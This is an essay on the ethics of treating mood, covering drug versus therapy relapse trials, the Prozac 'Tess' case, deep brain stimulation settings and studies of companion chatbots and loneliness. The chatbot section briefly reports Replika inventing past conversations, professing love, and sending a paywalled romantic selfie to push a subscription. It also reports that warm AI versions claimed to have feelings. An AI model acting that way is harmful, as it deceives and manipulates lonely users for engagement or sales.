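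About the same share of patients responded to medication (57.5%) as to therapy (58.3%). Patients had started with a score of at least 20 on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. To count as responders, they had to reach 12 or less and stay close to it, so some responders still had symptoms.

The 35 people who had responded to therapy then stopped having it, apart from up to three booster sessions over the next year. The researchers randomly assigned the 69 people who had responded to medication either to stay on it or to switch over four to six weeks to placebos that looked identical. Neither the patients nor their psychiatrists knew who was taking which. The researchers defined a relapse as at least two weeks of renewed depression. Patients who got through the year without one stopped all treatment, and the researchers followed them for another year.

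| Group | First year | Relapsed in first year | New episode in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy (35 people) | No therapy except booster sessions | 30.8% | 17.3% (5 of 20 people) |
| Medication, continued (34 people) | Same medication | 47.2% | 53.6% (7 of 14 people) |
| Medication, withdrawn (35 people) | Placebo | 76.2% | 2 of 6 people |

(The percentages are adjusted estimates, so they differ slightly from the raw counts.)

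People who had finished therapy were much less likely to relapse than people whose medication had stopped, and they did at least as well as people still taking medication. Their relapse rate was 30.8%, compared with 47.2% on continued medication, but this gap could easily be due to chance, so the trial does not show that therapy protected people better than continued medication. Four of the people who relapsed on medication had not been taking it as prescribed, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the relapse rate on continued medication fell to 42%.

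Martin can't use the 76.2% figure to predict what would happen if he stopped his tablets after a normal course of treatment, because the patients in the trial stopped after only four months. Hollon and colleagues stress that nobody would recommend stopping that early, and that they did so purely to find out whether the effect of therapy lasts. The comparison is also weaker than a fully randomized one, because chance decided which medication patients got the placebo, but the therapy group consisted of whoever had responded to therapy. If therapy works best for people who were less likely to relapse anyway, the trial would exaggerate its lasting effect.

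It is also unclear which treatment caused the difference. *Is Cognitive Therapy Enduring or Antidepressant Medications Iatrogenic?* (Hollon, 2020) notes that most episodes of depression end on their own. Therapy may protect people after it stops, or medication may suppress symptoms while prolonging the underlying episode, which resurfaces when the medication stops. Hollon regards this as unresolved. If the second explanation is right, some of Joan's advantage would come from not having taken medication rather than from the skills she learned.

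### The wider evidence

Other trials suggest that psychological treatment has a lasting effect. In Dobson, Hollon and colleagues' *Randomized Trial of Behavioral Activation, Cognitive Therapy, and Antidepressant Medication*, relapse over the following year was again more common among people who switched from medication to a placebo than among those who had received psychological treatment. *The effect of CBT and its modifications for relapse prevention* pooled 16 trials with 1,945 participants. Among people who had recovered from depression, cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which includes Joan's treatment, halved the risk of a new episode in the first year compared with control conditions.

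The same analysis covered mindfulness-based cognitive therapy, which teaches people to observe their thoughts without getting caught up in them. The risk of relapse was about 24% lower with this therapy than with continued medication. But compared with control conditions, it helped only people with at least three past episodes.

The protection is far from complete. *Cost-effectiveness of nurse-led self-help for recurrent depression in the primary care setting* cites a study of people with at least four previous episodes. Over five and a half years, 75% of those who had preventive cognitive therapy became depressed again, compared with 95% of those who had usual care. It also cites a meta-analysis in which continuing CBT after recovery reduced recurrences from 73% to 40%, which suggests that people can lose some protection when therapy stops, too.

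The most recent evidence concerns people in Martin's position, who are well on an antidepressant and thinking of stopping. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, describes a review in *The Lancet Psychiatry* as the largest analysis so far of ways to stop, with 76 trials and more than 17,000 adults. About four fifths of the trials were about depression and the rest were about anxiety. According to The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, the reviewers searched for trials up to April 2025 and classed a dose reduction as slow if it took more than four weeks.

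Compared with stopping antidepressants abruptly, reducing the dose slowly with psychological support cut the risk of relapse by 48%. Staying on the standard dose cut it by 49%, and staying on it with psychological support cut it by 60%. Slow reduction without support was not clearly better than stopping abruptly. Support may therefore make up for much of the protection people lose when they stop the drug, but Pulse notes that the evidence about the support was of low quality. The reviewers also said their findings do not show that antidepressants are unnecessary or that psychotherapy alone is adequate.

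Many people stay well after stopping antidepressants. In *Do withdrawal symptoms predict depression relapse after antidepressant cessation?*, 54 of the 83 patients with a known outcome remained well and 29 relapsed. These patients had taken them for about three years on average, compared with four months in the 2005 trial.

Which treatment helps depends on the person. *Cognitive and Behavior Therapy in the Treatment and Prevention of Depression* reports that antidepressants have a clearer advantage over placebo in more severe depression, and that more than half of people with major depression get little benefit from the drug itself. It also reports no evidence that having taken an antidepressant lowers a person's later risk of depression. *Psychological interventions for preventing relapse in individuals with partial remission of depression* found that, for people who had only partly recovered,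 psychological treatment cut the risk of relapse over a year by about 40% but did not clearly improve quality of life at 60 weeks.

Many patients have both treatments. Hollon and DeRubeis (2014) found that adding cognitive therapy to medication helped more people recover than medication alone, but only among those whose depression was severe and not chronic. The 2005 trial excluded people with a history of psychosis or bipolar I disorder and anyone who needed hospital care because of suicide risk, so its results are not a reason for people in those groups to refuse medication.

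### The withdrawal test

These trials suggest another way to place a benefit on the scale between delivered and achieved, by checking how much of it remains after the help ends. If it all disappears, it depended entirely on the help, but if it lasts, the person may now be sustaining it herself. Joan's recovery seems more likely than Martin's to last without help, although she still has a 31% risk of relapse in the first year.

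The answer depends on what counts as help and how long we wait. Joan's booster sessions were a little more therapy, so a strict withdrawal of help would have excluded them. Some patients in the trial spread these sessions over the year, while others saved them in case they ran into trouble. A benefit may also last for one year but be gone after five.

### Tess on and off Prozac

Whether such dependence is bad is partly an ethical question. The best-known case is a patient whom the psychiatrist Peter Kramer calls Tess in *Listening to Prozac*. He describes her as the eldest of ten children from a very poor family. She was abused as a child, and her father was an alcoholic who died when she was twelve. She brought up her siblings and later became a successful manager. Kramer met her in her early thirties, when she was severely depressed after an affair with a married man.

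Kramer first gave her imipramine, an older antidepressant. After a month she said, "I am myself again." She no longer met the criteria for depression, but she still burst into tears whenever Kramer mentioned the man who had left her, and she found negotiations with a trade union unusually upsetting. He eventually switched her to Prozac. Within weeks she was going on several dates a weekend. She also became firmer with the union and lost interest in the man who had left her. She told Kramer that she now thought she had been depressed all her life.

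She stopped taking Prozac after about nine months and continued to do well, although she felt less energetic and sharp. About eight months later, she told Kramer she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself." She had lived in roughly this state for most of her adult life, so Kramer wondered who she had been all those years. He was not sure she was depressed, but he prescribed Prozac again and her confidence returned.

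Kramer was uneasy about how much the drug had changed Tess. He wondered whether she had become blander, and whether she would give up her volunteer work in the housing projects where she grew up. She kept volunteering, though she made more time for herself. He coined the phrase "cosmetic psychopharmacology" for giving such drugs to people who are not ill but would like a different temperament. He admitted that some of his discomfort might be arbitrary and rest on the assumption that a melancholy person is morally better than a cheerful one.

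Ahlin Marceta (2020), in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, thinks the case produces conflicting intuitions. Tess's own report seems a good reason to believe she was herself on Prozac, yet it seems odd that a person should need a drug to be herself. One explanation is that the drug restored the person she had been before the abuse. But this assumes she has an underlying self that stays the same whatever happens to her.

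Tess's result on the withdrawal test is mixed. She lost some of her energy when she stopped taking Prozac, but she stayed well for months. Stopping also did not undo what she had done while taking it. She had moved to another town, earned a large pay rise and given her mother a birthday party at which they could acknowledge how hard the past had been.

### Happiness detached from activity

The President's Council on Bioethics' *Beyond Therapy* (2003) gives a more general reason to worry about drugs that improve mood. The Council, which advised President George W. Bush, argued that people want their satisfaction to come from what they do and from the people they love. A drug that produced satisfaction directly could separate happiness from the activities that normally produce it, and a person who was already content might have less reason to pursue those activities.

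This argument owes a good deal to Aristotle's view that happiness is an activity. It is strongest against a drug that keeps someone contented whatever she does. It is much weaker against the treatment of depression, which the Council accepted, because depression already detaches feeling from activity. Before treatment, Tess was doing valuable work and could take no pleasure in anything. If an antidepressant lets a person enjoy her work and friends again, it restores the connection that the Council wanted to protect. (Whether a feeling fits the situation that prompts it is a further question.)

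The Council's worry might still apply to Tess's second course of Prozac, when she was not clearly ill. But the drug made her more active, and she still had to do the negotiating and go on the dates herself. The Council would have a better case if she had felt equally cheerful about staying with a man who treated her badly.

In *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000), David DeGrazia replies to the worry about authenticity. He argues that people partly decide who they want to be and try to become that person, so the self is not simply something to discover. A person can therefore be true to herself while changing herself, including by taking a drug. On this view, Martin exercises agency in choosing his treatment even if he contributes little to how it works.

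Focquaert and Schermer (2015) explain in *Moral Enhancement* that, on DeGrazia's later theory, a change is authentic only if the person identifies with both the new trait and how she came to have it. Tess plainly identified with her new confidence. She was less comfortable with where it came from, and spoke of a mild but persistent sense of dislocation.

Tess asked to go back on Prozac after eight months without it, and her request is better evidence about the drug than anything she said in the first happy weeks of treatment. If Prozac makes people more confident, it could also have made her more confident that the drug was good for her. After eight months, it could hardly have been influencing her judgment directly, though slipping back into depression may also impair a person's judgment.

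### Undergoing a change and taking part in it

DeGrazia's reply concerns the choice of a treatment, while Focquaert and Schermer are more interested in what happens afterwards. They distinguish active interventions, which work only through the person's own psychological or behavioural effort, from passive ones, which bring about the change by themselves. Cognitive behavioural therapy is active and electrical brain stimulation is passive, though they regard the distinction as a continuum. Their main subject is the use of such methods to make people morally better, but they say their arguments are also relevant to medical treatment.

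They give two reasons for being more careful with passive interventions. First, active change is gradual and needs the person's cooperation, so she can think about it as it happens, accept some changes and reject others. If Joan started to feel that therapy was making her cold towards her friends, she could drop that part. Second, passive changes can be so sudden that she cannot fit them into the story of her life, or so subtle that she does not notice them. Focquaert and Schermer still consider passive interventions acceptable if the person gives informed consent and gets counselling that helps her reflect on the changes.

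In a later reply to commentators, the two philosophers called drugs more passive than therapy but potentially more active than brain stimulation, since people can reflect on a drug's effects and decide whether to keep taking it. They also said that mild or moderate personality changes from antidepressants are not necessarily a problem. Tess's change was neither mild nor gradual, but she noticed it, discussed it with Kramer and decided what to do.

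The distinction has critics. Gaus argues in *Active participation in one's own moral enhancement* that such participation is "either rare or worthless". It is certainly difficult to say what Joan takes part in. She decides to examine a thought, but does not decide to find the evidence convincing, and she has no direct control over how her brain changes as she practises. Still, she follows reasons she can understand and question. Martin may understand how his tablets work, but his understanding does not help them work.

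Medication can also be the better option for someone who may change their mind. If Martin dislikes what the drug does to him, he can reduce the dose with his doctor's help, and the effects will probably fade. Joan can stop going to therapy, but she cannot easily unlearn a way of thinking that has become habitual. A change that lasts only as long as the help does is a less secure benefit, but it is easier to reverse if the person regrets it.

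### What the withdrawal test measures

Insulin clearly fails the withdrawal test. Without it, a woman with type 1 diabetes would soon become dangerously ill, however many years she had been taking it. Nobody thinks she should therefore try to manage without it, or that her health is worth less to her because it depends on a drug. She may also be quite skilled at checking her blood sugar and adjusting her doses. So failing the test is no objection to a treatment, and it does not show that the person contributes nothing.

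A benefit can also pass the test without any agency. Suppose a surgeon could make a small, permanent change to Martin's brain while he was unconscious, so that he never became depressed again. He would need no further help, and his recovery would probably last longer than Joan's, but he would have done nothing to bring it about. The vaccinated child's immunity is another such benefit.

The test becomes harder to apply when a drug restores the ability to act. Depression can take away the energy, concentration and hope that a person needs to do anything about it, including therapy homework. *Defining Autonomy in Psychiatry* describes mental illness as disturbing both a person's competence and her authenticity. If so, Martin's tablets may restore his agency instead of replacing it. He might use a good year on medication to finish a qualification and make up with his brother. If he then stopped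 taking the tablets and became depressed again, his mood would fail the test, but he would still have the qualification and perhaps his brother's company. The test therefore has to be applied to each benefit separately.

Drugs can also support learning directly. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* quotes a proposal that drugs should have a "*facilitating*, rather than *determining*" role in moral change, meaning they would help a person learn without settling what she ends up believing. Antidepressants could do the same for someone too depressed to start therapy. She would gain her skills partly because of the drug, much as Nina can climb partly because of her instructor, and she could keep them after she stopped taking it.

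The test does measure how far a benefit depends on continued help, which matters for practical reasons. Joan's skills, like Ruth's breathing exercise, cannot run out, and therapy may cost less in the long run. Hollon and colleagues estimated that, at 2005 prices, therapy cost about twice as much as medication over the first four months, but that medication became the more expensive treatment after another eight months. Anyone who relies on a continuing supply also has reason to care who controls it.

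The test is only indirect evidence about agency, because a benefit can last for many reasons. To count Joan's lasting recovery as achieved through her own agency, we would need to know that she stays well because she uses what she learned. Hollon and colleagues say it is still unclear why the effect of therapy lasts. Therapy may change what people believe, or only how they react to their thoughts, and either change might become automatic. Researchers could learn more by recording how often former patients use their skills under stress, and whether those who use them are the ones who stay well.

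Some people value independence from treatment for its own sake. In *Supporting frail older people with depression and anxiety*, most participants gave independence a very high priority. They associated antidepressants with dependency, and some saw refusing them as a sign of inner strength, particularly when their symptoms were less severe. They found talking therapies less threatening because these helped them to reach their own solutions. For such people, a recovery that lasts without tablets may be better in a way that relapse rates do not measure. But the same values could lead a severely depressed person to refuse a drug that would help.

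Martin may not share these values. If he is well, tolerates the tablets and does not mind taking them, his reliance on them need not make his life worse than Joan's. If he does mind, he can ask his doctor about slowly reducing the dose while learning some of the skills Joan learned.

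## A brain implant that sets a patient's mood

Martin's doctor can change his dose but cannot choose how cheerful he will be. Deep brain stimulation comes closer to giving a doctor that choice. A surgeon places electrodes in the patient's brain and connects them to a battery under the skin near the collarbone. The battery sends pulses of current through the electrodes into the surrounding brain tissue, and in some patients mood changes as soon as a clinician adjusts the voltage.

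Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, describes a 33-year-old German man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, had eased his symptoms. When the implant's battery needed replacing, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his wellbeing and anxiety from 1 to 10.

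| Setting | Wellbeing | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

At 4 volts the man smiled broadly and compared the feeling to being high on drugs. He and Synofzik agreed on 3 volts, which would also make the battery last longer. The next day, before going home, he said he felt fine but wanted a higher setting so that he would be a "little happier" in the coming weeks.

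Synofzik refused, telling the man that permanent rapture might not be healthy and that his mood needed room to rise and fall so that he could experience good events as good. Synofzik and two colleagues published the case in 2012 as "How Happy Is Too Happy?". They argued that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks, since patients do not calibrate their own heart pacemakers. They did not think raising someone's happiness this way was necessarily unethical, but they saw no evidence that it would benefit people, and the system and operation cost at least $70,000. The man went home on 3 volts and soon stopped coming to his check-ups.

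Frank objects to the pacemaker comparison because few patients understand heart rhythms, whereas everyone is an expert on their own mood. Cost is also a weak reason here, since the man already had the implant. Synofzik's remark about good events is more persuasive because it concerns how the man's mood would relate to the rest of his life.

### The fit test

In 1989, Nozick called happiness precious but thought it was only one important thing among others. He imagined graphing a person's happiness over her lifetime. He thought most people would accept slightly less total happiness to have a life that improved instead of declining. He also doubted that people want to be happy all the time, because they also want other experiences, such as being moved by a tragedy.

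Nozick gave the example of someone who is proud of his art and believes his family loves him. The critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. Few people would call this a wonderful life, however happy it feels. Nozick concluded that we want "a life and a self that happiness is a fitting response to", and that we then want to respond with happiness.

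A feeling therefore passes the fit test if it is a response to something in the person's life that merits it. The deceived artist's happiness fails the test because the things he is happy about are not real. Nozick's remark also suggests that something is missing when a person's life merits happiness and she feels none.

In *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, Kahane (2011) explains what it means for a feeling to be merited. He distinguishes *hedonic reasons* to make ourselves feel better from *affective reasons* to feel a particular way. A headache gives a person a hedonic reason to take a painkiller, while a death gives her an affective reason to grieve. She can have a reason to grieve even though she cannot grieve at will, just as evidence gives people reasons to believe things even though they cannot believe at will. When the two kinds of reason conflict, Kahane thinks we usually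 put affective reasons first. Few of us would think it right to go on a pleasant holiday if doing so would prevent us from grieving for someone we loved.

A mood-improving drug might make a person feel good when she has reason to feel bad. Kahane also considers the objection that even when she has reason to feel good, her good mood could come from the drug and not from that reason. Her feeling would then *conform* to her reasons without *responding* to them. Similarly, if a pill caused someone to believe in evolution, his belief would be true but not based on the evidence.

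Kahane replies that conforming may be second best but is better than nothing. If someone's upbringing prevents him from accepting the evidence for evolution, he may be better off getting a true belief from a pill than keeping a false belief. Similarly, a drug-induced feeling can be appropriate if the person has reason to feel it. A drug might even help her respond to her reasons, because mood affects how easily people notice and appreciate what is good.

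### What caused a feeling and whether it fits

A widow's grief fits her loss. Cheerfulness at her husband's funeral would not fit, whether it came from a drug or from a naturally sunny temperament. Learned skills can also produce feelings that do not fit. Kahane suggests that some forms of cognitive therapy may work by suppressing people's responses to things that really are bad. This seems less of a worry for Joan, who checks her thoughts against the evidence.

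Suppose a depressed woman learns that her daughter has recovered from cancer, and feels nothing. Her numbness does not fit the news, even though no drug or device caused it. If a stimulator enabled her to feel glad, her gladness would fit. To find out whether she was responding to the news or merely conforming to it, we could ask how she would have felt if the news had been bad. If she would have been just as glad, the match was a coincidence. If she would have been frightened, the stimulator has helped her respond to what happens.

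The man with the stimulator became happier because Synofzik raised the voltage. Nothing else in his life had improved between 2 volts and 4, so his added happiness was not a response to his life, though he may have had some reason to be glad that his anxiety had just disappeared. Relieving the anxiety is easier to defend than raising his happiness, because he probably had little reason to be so anxious. But if his happiness had stayed at 10 for weeks, it would have suited the events of some days and not others, and good news could not have made him any happier.

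Researchers disagree about what stimulation should do for people with depression. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped pioneer the treatment, told Frank that stimulation takes away something that was troubling her patients, like lifting a foot off a brake. Her first patient felt a sudden calm that she compared to seeing the first shoots of spring. Another went home and waited for euphoria, and Mayberg explained that there was nothing to wait for and that the patient had to fill her life herself. On this account, stimulation leaves patients free to respond to their lives.

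Mayberg criticizes colleagues who stimulate the reward system to "inject positive". One of them, the psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer, who was also a co-author of Synofzik's, replies that the central symptom of depression is the inability to feel pleasure, and that desire and enjoyment drive people to pursue their goals. The fit test does not favour either approach in general. A person who cannot enjoy anything cannot respond properly to good events, so stimulating her reward system might also help her feelings fit her life.

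### A stimulator that responds to a brain signal

Standard deep brain stimulation for depression runs day and night. Krystal, Chang and colleagues note in *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression* that its two largest randomized trials found no significant benefit. In the larger one, with 90 patients, 20% responded to real stimulation and 17% to sham stimulation. Symptoms vary between people and over time, so one possible explanation is that many patients received current in the wrong place or when they did not need it.

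A *closed-loop* stimulator delivers current only when it detects a signal linked to symptoms. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression*, Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues (2021) tested one in a 36-year-old woman who had been severely depressed since childhood. Several combinations of antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy had not helped her. The researchers first placed ten electrodes in her brain for ten days, while she repeatedly rated her symptoms. Fast electrical activity called gamma waves was stronger in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, when her symptoms were worse. Stimulating a different region, the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, relieved her symptoms.

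The researchers then implanted a permanent device, which works as follows.

1. An electrode in the amygdala continuously records electrical activity.
2. The device checks whether the gamma waves exceed a set threshold.
3. If they do, a second electrode stimulates the ventral capsule and ventral striatum for six seconds.
4. The device goes back to monitoring. It can deliver at most 300 bursts a day, or 30 minutes of current, so that stimulation in the evening does not disturb her sleep.

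The woman could not feel the bursts. Her score on a standard 60-point depression scale fell from 33 before treatment to 14 after 12 days. Several months later it was below 10, which counts as remission. The device detected the signal 468 times a day on average, so it must have reached its limit on many days.

The patient improved dramatically after other treatments had failed, but this is only one case. The clinicians sometimes knew which stimulation she was receiving, and nobody compared months of closed-loop treatment with months of sham treatment. Scangos and colleagues say they did not set out to establish whether the treatment works, which would require a randomized trial.

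Later evidence is still limited. Krystal and colleagues list six participants in the woman's trial but give no outcome figures. DataLookout's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression* shows the trial as still recruiting. UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression* describes a similar study.

In November 2026, researchers at Zhejiang University in China announced that all six patients in a closed-loop trial of a brain implant had improved and five had reached remission, according to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026). The trial had no control group, the team had not published a paper, and the team's leader founded the company that plans to run further trials.

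Standard stimulation has also produced better results in studies where everyone knows they are receiving it. HealthDay's *Deep Brain Stimulation Yields Improvements in Refractory Depression* (2025) reports that 50% of the 26 patients in a Chinese study responded during such a phase and 35% reached remission. In *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025) cite a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients were long-term responders, and add that no regulator had yet approved the treatment for depression.

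### Who sets the mood

The German patient helped to choose his setting, but Synofzik had the final say. A dial would give patients control in Sen's sense, but it would also have risks. Frank describes a 1986 report about an American woman who had an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain and could adjust the current herself. She found the stimulation erotic and sometimes spent whole days pressing the button. Although she controlled the current, she largely stopped directing the rest of her life. Over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene, developed an irregular heartbeat, and wore an open sore into the finger she used on the control.

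One extreme case does not show that most patients would misuse a dial. Schlaepfer told Frank that he had never seen hypomania, a state of unusually high mood and energy, in the patients he stimulated in another part of the reward system. Clinicians could also set safe limits and let the patient choose a level within them. *Losing Meaning* notes that a remote control can already switch a stimulator on or off and adjust its settings.

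With a closed-loop device, nobody decides when each burst of stimulation occurs. But Scangos and colleagues chose the signal, the threshold and the daily limit, so the device applies their decisions hundreds of times a day. The patient has effective power over her treatment only if it would change when her preferences changed. Suppose she wanted to feel sad on the evening after a friend's funeral. The device might still deliver current, because the researchers chose a signal that tracked how severe her symptoms were, not whether she had reason to feel bad.

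Of the researchers interviewed for *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57% raised concerns about patients' autonomy and control over stimulation. One suggested that a patient may see a tremor as just a dysfunction but her mood as part of who she is.

Popular Science's *A brain implant to treat depression gets FDA greenlight to start trials* describes an implant that works only while the patient wears a special baseball cap, so she could end a session by taking off the cap. The head of Motif Neurotech, which is developing the implant, compares the technology to a continuous glucose monitor for diabetes. The comparison has limits because a fitting mood, unlike a healthy blood sugar level, depends on whether a friend has just died.

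### What patients report

The woman in Scangos and colleagues' study, whom news reports call Sarah, describes the device as helping her act. The Swaddle's *Brain Implant Offers Hope For Treatment‑Resistant Depression* quotes her as saying it "augments the therapy and self-care I've learned". Her upsetting thoughts still come up, but they no longer set off the same cycle. She also said the device had allowed her to return to her "best self", according to BBRF's *Positive Preliminary Results in Highly Personalized Deep-Brain Stimulation Therapy for Treatment-Resistant Depression*. If she is right, the implant restored some of her agency, much as Martin's tablets may have done for him. But she is one patient who did very well, and others might describe it differently.

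*Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* gives a more mixed picture, based on interviews with 18 patients who had standard stimulators. Seven had hypomanic phases that lasted about two days, usually after a voltage increase. Most enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, so the German patient's request was not unusual. But two found their energy and high spirits a bit "too much", and nine of the 18 reported memory problems.

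*Losing Meaning* reports that some patients in other studies have felt alienated or "like a robot", though researchers do not know how common this is or whether stimulation causes it. For *I Miss Being Me*, Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's disease because few researchers had asked patients how stimulation affected their sense of self. Parkinson's disease can itself affect mood and thinking, so these patients' experiences may not be a good guide to what people with depression would report.

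### Moods without an object, and misery that fits

The fit test works best for feelings about something in particular, such as grief over a death. Kahane describes a mood as a disposition that shapes a person's whole emotional outlook for a time. Someone can be cheerful all morning without being cheerful about anything, so it is hard to say what would make a mood fitting. Nozick might answer that it should fit the person's life as a whole, but Synofzik could not use that standard to choose between 3 and 3.5 volts for the man's implant.

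We also cannot assume that a person's mood fitted her life before anyone altered it. Kahane cites research suggesting that people's usual level of happiness depends considerably on innate factors and tends to return to much the same level even after a bereavement or a lottery win. If so, some people are gloomier than their lives merit, and a drug or stimulator could make their moods fit their lives better. Kahane also argues that people should generally give more weight to the good than to the bad in their feelings. This would favour a fairly cheerful setting, though he does not think that anyone should smile brightly while a loved one is dying.

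It may therefore be more useful to ask whether a setting leaves a person able to respond to events than whether it produces the correct usual level of mood. The German patient might have been a little happier at 3.5 volts and still able to enjoy good news and feel sad about bad news. Synofzik's worry would then have been a reason to refuse 4 volts, but not necessarily a small increase. His doctors could have tried one for a few weeks to see how he reacted to ordinary events.

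Fitting feelings can also be terrible for the person who has them. Kahane imagines a man who has lost his job or is going through a bitter break-up, and whose unhappiness is in proportion to his troubles. Kahane thinks it would be wrong for the man to take a pill that greatly reduced this unhappiness. But a hedonist would say that the pill makes his life go better by relieving his suffering, whatever he has reason to feel.

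Kahane's argument does not refute hedonism, because he leaves open whether responding to affective reasons adds to a person's welfare. He also allows that suffering may become so bad that relieving it should come first. Someone who values fitting feelings could say that a widow who never grieved would miss part of what her marriage meant to her. That seems plausible, but it does not make the pain of grief good for her, and it would be a poor reason to deny a grieving widow relief if she could no longer sleep or look after her children.

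## Companion chatbots that comfort lonely people

A companion chatbot changes how a person feels by talking with her. Replika, one of the best known, began after its co-founder Eugenia Kuyda used a dead friend's text messages to make a chatbot that imitated the friend. Its website now offers an "AI companion who cares". Users choose the companion's name, appearance and personality. They can have it as a friend for free, or pay for a subscription to make it a partner, sister or mentor.

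Suppose Owen has moved to a new city. At eleven one night he writes to his companion chatbot that nobody at work spoke to him all day. It answers within seconds that this sounds painful and that it is glad he told it. It remembers that the same thing happened last week and asks whether he ever spoke to the colleague who likes cycling. It is never busy or tired, and Owen does not have to ask about its day. After twenty minutes he feels less lonely and goes to bed.

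Real conversations can be less smooth. Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) each used the free version of Replika for about two weeks in September 2023 and kept a journal. Their chatbots forgot what the researchers had said, invented past conversations and proposed running a marathon together. One told its user that it missed and loved her. Another offered a "regular" or a "romantic" selfie and, when the user chose the regular one, sent a blurred romantic one that only subscribers could open. Replika also did not affirm everything its users said. When one researcher pretended to be spreading rumours about a colleague on sick leave, it suggested giving the colleague the benefit of the doubt.

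### Relief during a conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such conversations help. They randomly assigned participants to one of several 15-minute activities and measured how lonely participants felt before and after on a 100-point scale. The researchers built the chatbot on an early OpenAI model.

| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
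|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as the person did. Both effects were small, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. Loneliness also fell slightly among people watching YouTube, but that drop could have been chance. The result does not show that a chatbot is as good as a friend, because the person was a stranger whom the researchers had also recruited online.

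In a second experiment, 314 people talked with an improved chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. Loneliness fell during the sessions, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average (0.20 standard deviations). It also fell over the week, but at least as fast among the people who had no chatbot. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that participants may have felt cared for because they were asked about their loneliness every day. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a conversation makes people feel less lonely for a while, but not that the chatbot made them less lonely between conversations.

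### What changes over weeks and months

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for longer in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. The team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, recruited 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and showed an interest in the relationship. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version and a topic, either personal matters or British politics.

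At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4. Warm versions also improved people's mood slightly more during a conversation, but this advantage faded too. After a month, people who had talked with a warm AI were no better off than those who had talked with a cold one. Their emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, differed by 0.00 standard deviations, and their loneliness and social contact differed by 0.04, which was not statistically significant. People who had discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

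These comparisons are between kinds of AI, not between having an AI and having none. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation, and people who had daily personal conversations ended up no better off than this group. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so this comparison is weaker.

A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI has a similar limitation, because every participant used a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They varied whether participants typed or spoke and what they talked about. The revised paper reports that these assigned differences had no significant effects. People who chose to use ChatGPT more fared worse, but this may be because lonelier people talk to it more. The MIT Media Lab cautions that the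 study cannot establish what caused such differences between users.

A Canadian trial randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to text another new student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal, every day for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Only the students who texted each other became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, while the chatbot did no better than the journal. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the student.

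A chatbot did as much good as a stranger in 15 minutes, but the stranger did more good over two weeks. One possible explanation comes from the behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley, quoted in Fortune (2026), who thinks a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by someone else. A fellow student is also somebody to sit next to in a lecture. However, *CoMPASS* (2026) cites two studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

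The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), is observational. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service with many chatbot characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing. Both links were weak (standardized coefficients of about −0.17 and 0.15). The follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing at the same time, so people may have turned to chatbots because they had nobody to see. Nearly two thirds of the original group did not return, and they may have differed from those who did.

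Relief has some value even if it does not last. If Owen has a better hour every night for a year, a hedonist will count all of those hours toward his welfare. But he may also lose something if he would otherwise have spent some of that time with his colleagues.

### A chatbot that teaches coping skills

Therabot, by contrast, is meant to help people do what Joan learned to do with her therapist. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed it and trained it on conversations that drew on cognitive behavioural therapy. If Owen told it that nobody had spoken to him, it might ask what he thought this meant and help him check whether he was right.

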